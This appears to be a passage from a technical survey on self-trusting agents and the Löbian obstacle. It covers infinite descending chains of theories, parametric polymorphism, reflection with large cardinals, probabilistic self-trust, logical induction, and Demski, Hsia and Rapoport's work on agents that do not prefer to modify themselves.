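Relaxing the parent's standard so that it can act on the weaker conclusion brings the countdown back in another form. If B has the same relaxed standard, the parent can prove only that it is assertible that it is assertible that the outcome is acceptable. The parent must therefore always tolerate one more "assertible" than its successor. All the agents can use the same theory, but a parent that tolerates seven layers must build a successor that tolerates at most six.

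Weaver keeps the count from running out by replacing the numbers of layers with symbols κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, and adding axioms that make each one 1 greater than the next. Any finite number of these axioms can be true together, so the whole set is consistent, but no ordinary numbers satisfy all of them. He calls his solution nonstandard and says that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's two constructions of endless chains are broadly similar. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, notes that the theories in one of those chains are consistent but unsound.

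## Chains of theories that descend without end

The descending hierarchy gives only finite chains, because each successor needs a smaller ordinal than its parent. To continue forever, proof-based agents would need an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, one for each successive agent, in which each theory proves that the next is sound. The sequence can't return to T₀, because the proofs along the way would then combine into a proof in T₀ of its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The theorem doesn't obviously exclude a sequence that never repeats.

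### The naive waterfall

The simplest attempt defines each T_n as PA plus the uniform reflection scheme of T_(n+1). This definition never reaches a starting point, but the diagonal lemma gives a single formula that describes the axioms of all the theories. Every theory in this sequence, which researchers call the naive waterfall, is inconsistent. Let χ be the sentence "every T_n is inconsistent".

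1. Reason in PA, and suppose that PA proves χ.
2. Each T_n contains PA, so T_n proves χ, and in particular proves that T_(n+1) is inconsistent.
3. But the reflection axioms of T_n imply that T_(n+1) is consistent. So T_n is inconsistent, whatever n is.
4. Lines 1 to 3 show that PA proves □χ → χ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves χ, and since PA is sound, χ is true.

Line 3 uses only the consistency of T_(n+1), so weakening the reflection scheme to Con(T_(n+1)) doesn't help.

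Stiennon gives another proof in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, based on a theorem by Will Sawin with contributions from Fallenstein. According to the theorem, a recursive definition of this kind has only one solution, up to equivalence, even if the recursion never ends. A sequence of inconsistent theories satisfies the waterfall's definition, so it is the only solution. Löb's theorem also follows from this result in a few lines.

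Truth predicates lead to the same problem. *Waterfall Truth Predicates*, a forum post, considers an infinite series of truth predicates, each of which applies to sentences containing only later predicates in the series. With these predicates one can prove soundness at each level, which brings back the naive waterfall. The post compares this to Yablo's paradox, an infinite list of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are untrue.

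### Herreshoff's repair

The argument against the waterfall needs PA to prove that *every* T_n vouches for the next theory. Herreshoff found a sequence for which this is true but PA can't prove it. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". T_n consists of PA and, for each formula φ, the axiom:

- If ψ(n), then for every x, if T_(n+1) proves φ(x), then φ(x).

If ZFC is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, and PA proves each case by calculation. So each T_n proves the whole uniform reflection scheme of T_(n+1). But the general statement "for every n, ψ(n)" is Con(ZFC), which PA doesn't prove. Albert Visser constructed a sequence with the same property in 1988, and Łełyk and Walsh prove his theorem with the same device in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025).

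The theories are consistent if ZFC is:

1. Reason in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest code of a contradiction.
2. Then ψ(n) is false, and PA can check this. The extra axioms of T_n therefore add nothing, and T_n is equivalent to PA.
3. So T_(n−1) is equivalent to PA + RFN(PA), and T₀ is equivalent to PA with n rounds of uniform reflection. ZFC proves that all such theories are consistent.
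4. ZFC therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
5. Now step outside ZFC. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC would prove this by writing out the contradiction. By line 4, ZFC would then prove its own consistency, and so would be inconsistent.

The other theories are consistent too. If T_(n+1) were inconsistent, T_n would prove both that it is and that it isn't.

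However, every T_n proves the false sentence "ZFC is inconsistent". Let A be that sentence, and let χ now be "every T_n proves A".

1. Reason in PA, and suppose that PA proves χ.
2. T_n contains PA, so T_n proves that T_(n+1) proves A.
3. By its axiom for A, T_n proves that if ψ(n) holds, then A. If ψ(n) fails, n codes a contradiction in ZFC, so A holds in that case as well.
4. So T_n proves A, whatever n is. By Löb's theorem, PA proves χ.

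The false theorem also explains how the theories can be consistent. Models of T₀ contain a non-standard number that codes a contradiction in ZFC, and the countdown stops at that number with plain PA. Each theory's reflection principle therefore applies to a successor that is one step closer to the end. The standard natural numbers contain no such number, so the countdown never ends there.

This should worry designers of safe agents, because an agent that uses T₀ would approve a plan that is safe only if ZFC is inconsistent. Agents that use such a chain can also procrastinate forever, because each theory justifies trusting the next one's arguments for waiting.

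### An unspecified number that counts down

Fallenstein found a way for all the agents to use a single theory, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper calls parametric polymorphism. The theory, T_κ, is PA with a new constant κ, which stands for some natural number. For each formula φ, T_κ has the axiom:

- If κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

An agent that uses T_κ can therefore accept the theorems of an equal after lowering κ by 1.

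These axioms are true whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, their condition fails, so they hold trivially. If all the axioms are true when κ is n, then the theorems of T_κ are also true when κ is n, which is all the axioms require when κ is n + 1. By induction, the axioms are true for every value. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because T_κ proves only that it is consistent if κ > 0, and it can't prove that κ > 0, since 0 is a possible value.

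Suppose an agent may act only if it can prove "there will be no disaster in the next κ steps", and its successor follows the same rule. If κ > 0, the parent can conclude from the successor's proof that there will be no disaster for κ − 1 steps after the successor takes over. If the parent's own step is also safe, that makes κ safe steps in total. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove. The parent can therefore approve a successor with the same theory and the same standard, and so can every later agent. Each agent proves only the statement about κ, but we can see from outside that the guarantee holds for every value of κ, so no disaster ever happens.

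The countdown also prevents procrastination. Suppose the agent has to prove "someone will press the button within κ + 1 steps". If κ = 0, the button must be pressed now. Since the agent can't exclude this case, it can't justify waiting.

### Sound theories that trust less

At a workshop in December 2013, Christiano and Fallenstein found a sequence of sound theories by having each theory assert less about the next. Their T_n is PA with one extra axiom, "if ψ(n), then T_(n+1) is consistent". Fallenstein shows that the earlier consistency proof still works, with rounds of consistency in place of rounds of reflection. Each T_n is then sound, because T_(n+1) is consistent and so the one axiom T_n adds to PA is true.

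An agent can approve its successor if the agent's goal is a Π₁ sentence, because consistency guarantees that Π₁ theorems are true. "For every t, no disaster happens by time t" is such a goal, provided that a finite calculation can settle each case. "Someone will press the button eventually" is a Σ₁ sentence, so T_n does not guarantee that the successor's arguments for waiting are sound. The false theorem of Herreshoff's theories, that ZFC is inconsistent, is also Σ₁.

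The restriction to Π₁ goals is less severe than it sounds. Fallenstein and Soares show that it covers some agents that maximize utility. Suppose that an agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, and that later steps count for less, so that the total is finite. To approve an action, the agent must prove that its expected total is at least as high as the default's. This comparison involves two infinite sums, but we can restate it as a claim about all pairs of finite horizons s and t:

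- The action's total up to step s, plus the most that could still come after s, is at least the default's total up to step t.

If the utilities and weights are computable fractions and we can compute the sum of all the weights, we can decide each case with a finite calculation, so the whole claim is Π₁.

The theories in this sequence still get weaker forever. T_n proves everything that T_(n+1) proves, because T_n can verify the extra axiom of T_(n+1), which is a Π₁ sentence. T_n also proves Con(T_(n+1)), which T_(n+1) does not. But Fallenstein points out that the theories' proof-theoretic ordinals can't keep falling, so they must all be the same from some stage on. He conjectured that every theory in the sequence has the ordinal of PA. By Gentzen's measure this is correct, because adding true Π₁ axioms such as Con(ZF) to PA doesn't raise its ordinal.

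So an endless chain need not lose much mathematics. Successors lose some consistency statements, but not anything like Goodstein's theorem, which none of these theories proves in the first place. We can also use ZFC instead of PA as the base theory, so that all the agents keep ordinary mathematics. For this version, ψ(n) can refer to contradictions in T₀ itself, a variant Fallenstein describes for PA. It is then enough to believe that ZFC, ZFC + Con(ZFC) and the later finite stages are consistent.

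### When endless descent is impossible

Logicians had studied such sequences long before anyone applied them to agents. Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could list an infinite sequence of consistent theories in which each proves the consistency of the next. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently showed that a program could, even if the theories have to be sound. But no such sequence exists if PA proves that every theory in it proves the consistency of the next. The argument for this is essentially the one against the naive waterfall. Herreshoff's and Fallenstein's sequences avoid the problem because PA can prove, for each theory individually, that it proves the consistency of the next, but can't prove that this holds for all of them.

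Stronger forms of trust are harder to maintain. In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh considered theories that vouch for each other's Π₃ theorems. They proved that no program can list an infinite sequence of this kind if all the Π₃ theorems of the first theory are true. This time, it makes no difference whether PA can verify the chain. Let S be the sentence "some program lists such a sequence". The proof shows that elementary arithmetic (EA) together with S would prove its own consistency:

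1. Reason in EA + S. Take such a sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … and delete T₀. Let D be the sentence "every theory in the shortened list proves that the Π₃ theorems of the next one are true".
2. D is true. It is also a Π₂ sentence, because it states that for every n there is a certain proof.
3. So not-D is a false Σ₂ sentence. T₀ can't prove it, because every Σ₂ sentence is also a Π₃ sentence if we add an idle quantifier. T₀ + D is therefore consistent.
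4. T₀ proves that the Π₃ theorems of T₁ are true. So T₀ + D proves S, with the shortened list as the example.
5. Since T₀ contains EA, EA + S is consistent.

By Gödel's theorem, EA + S is therefore inconsistent. EA is sound, so S is false.

This theorem shows that no improvement could make Herreshoff's theories sound. Uniform reflection covers all Π₃ sentences, so if a program can list an endless chain of theories in which each proves uniform reflection for the next, every theory in the chain proves something false.

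Line 3 fails for weaker kinds of trust, because a theory with only true Π₂ theorems can still prove the false Σ₂ sentence not-D. Pakhomov and Walsh used this fact to construct an infinite computable sequence of theories in which each proves the next one's Π₂ soundness. Each theory adds to EA the statement that a certain fragment of PA proves a false Σ₁ sentence. The nth theory also states that, for the code p of that proof, p − n rounds of Π₂ reflection are sound. The fragment is sound, so the added axioms are all false, but none of them has a false Π₂ consequence. Trust can thus extend one quantifier further than in Fallenstein's chain if we accept false axioms that have no false Π₂ consequences.

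Pakhomov and Walsh proved a stronger result for theories about sets of numbers. There is no infinite sequence of extensions of ACA₀ in which every theory has only true Π¹₁ theorems and proves that the next theory's Π¹₁ theorems are true. The proof is similar, but D now begins "there is a set that codes a sequence such that …", so the result covers sequences of any complexity, including those that no program can list.

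Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov asked whether more complicated sequences could also escape the restriction on Π₃ trust. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how the theories describe one another. One method uses a formula τ(n, x) that means "x is an axiom of T_n". If τ can be Π₁, there is an infinite sequence of theories whose Π₃ theorems are all true and in which each theory proves that the next one's Π₃ theorems are true. No such sequence exists if τ has to be Σ₁. Another method uses a formula that picks out a program for each theory's axioms. If each theory's proof about the next has to use that formula, such a sequence exists with a Π₂ formula but not with a Σ₂ formula.

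These positive results are of little use to an agent. To approve a successor, the agent has to recognize the successor's theory from a program it can inspect. It can't do this with a description that no finite calculation can confirm.

The Π₃ theorem rules out any sequence of theories that meets all five of these conditions: the sequence is infinite; the theories' descriptions of each other are computable; each theory proves that the Π₃ theorems of the next are true; it proves this of the theorems as stated, without altering them; and the first theory's Π₃ theorems are all true. Each construction therefore fails at least one of these conditions.

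| Construction | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|
| Descending stages of a progression | The chain ends. |
| Herreshoff's theories | They prove the falsehood that ZFC is inconsistent. |
| Parametric polymorphism | An agent must lower κ by 1 before it accepts a theorem. |
| Christiano and Fallenstein's sound theories | Trust covers only Π₁ theorems. |
| Łełyk and Walsh's sequences | The descriptions are not computable. |

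The sound theories and parametric polymorphism are clearly the best of these for an agent whose main task is to avoid disasters, because such an agent can do without what each gives up.

### Trust based on large cardinals

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar combined a countdown with much stronger mathematics. They worked in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic, and used a copy of this logic formalized within itself. They also assumed that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which provides a structure in which the axioms of the inner copy are true. Their software proves that a given sentence φ means the same thing inside this structure as outside, so the user can infer φ from "φ is provable".

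This step doesn't repeat on its own. Proofs in the inner copy can't use the assumption about the cardinal, and if they could, the outer logic would need to assume another, larger cardinal. In general, someone who assumes n + 1 nested inaccessible cardinals can trust proofs that assume n.

Fallenstein and Kumar's example is an operating system that can replace itself. Safe(t, v) means that version v, and any versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Version v installs a replacement w only if it receives a proof of this statement:

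- For every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, w).

If there are t + 1 such cardinals, then the proof is reliable for t, so w is safe for t updates and v is safe for t + 1. This is the same kind of guarantee that v requires of w, so w can use the same argument for its own replacements. Each additional update requires one more cardinal, but no version's argument has to specify how many updates are left.

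Fallenstein and Kumar's approach preserves full trust in proofs about safety for any finite number of updates. At the top of the chain, the designers still have to assume that t nested inaccessible cardinals exist for every t. This follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a stronger axiom that set theorists have studied for other reasons. The software for proving reflection principles works, but Fallenstein and Kumar left its use in an actual self-modifying system to later work.

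The theorem prover Milawa avoids such assumptions. It accepts a new proof checker only when given a proof that the old checker could already prove everything the new one can. This is a sensible rule for making a checker faster, but it doesn't allow the new checker to prove anything the old one couldn't.

### Probabilistic self-trust

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. That year, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed that a system can assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. If the probability of φ lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the system is certain that it does. The system can therefore know its own probabilities to any accuracy, but not exactly. A sentence asserting that its own probability is below ½ causes no contradiction, because the system can give it probability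 ½ and remain unsure whether the exact value is slightly lower.

This preserves much more self-knowledge than Tarski's theorem allows for truth, but it doesn't ensure that the system's confidence is justified. The system is still subject to the procrastination paradox. According to a comment in *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, reflective oracles are too. These are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. Another participant finds it hard to take the paradox seriously, since many methods of reasoning fail on infinite decision problems. This objection has some force against the infinite version of the paradox, but an agent that always finds a reason to delay would also miss any finite deadline that it doesn't include in its reasoning.

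Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, describes a reasoner that hasn't had time to work out everything its beliefs imply. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as market prices and requires that no trader with a feasible strategy can exploit them for unlimited profit. Such a reasoner comes to trust its future beliefs. If it assumes that it will later give a sentence a probability above p, it already gives the sentence a probability of at least about p. This holds only in the long run, and the reasoner's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary.

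### Agents that don't want to change themselves

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) replace proof of soundness with a comparison of expected utilities. By their definition, an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self when given the chance. They study updateless agents, which choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before making any observations.

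Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses a complete policy at the start, with an action for every possible observation. They assume the world is fair, meaning that utility depends on what the agent does and not on how it decides. Any policy that involves self-modification leads to the same behaviour as some policy without it, so self-modification offers no advantage. But this agent has already worked out everything it will ever do, which violates the Vingean principle.

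A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time, and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to choose between a red and a green button on two occasions, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red, although green twice would be better. Such an agent could benefit from modifying itself, so Demski and colleagues have to assume that these problems don't arise.

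Their main theorem states that, under several assumptions, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. A self-modification here fixes one later action in advance. The agent knows it will choose the later action by maximizing expected utility, though it may not know which one it will choose. If it expects that choice to be at least as good as any it could fix now, it has no reason to modify itself.

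The theorem depends most on its last condition, which Demski and colleagues call "Faith in Joint Argmax" and admit is rather strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. In effect, it plays the same role as the parent's assumption that whatever its successor proves is true. It is more modest, because it concerns the value of a choice and not the truth of all theorems, and Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out. But the agent still has to start with confidence in its later reasoning, and their theorem doesn't explain where that confidence comes from.

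Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches. They would like to extend them to agents that use logical induction, but these agents' early beliefs are arbitrary. This is a serious obstacle because an updateless agent relies on what it would have committed to at the beginning, when its beliefs were at their worst. They conjecture that further constraints on the early beliefs would allow more realistic theorems, though these would still be "woefully unrealistic".
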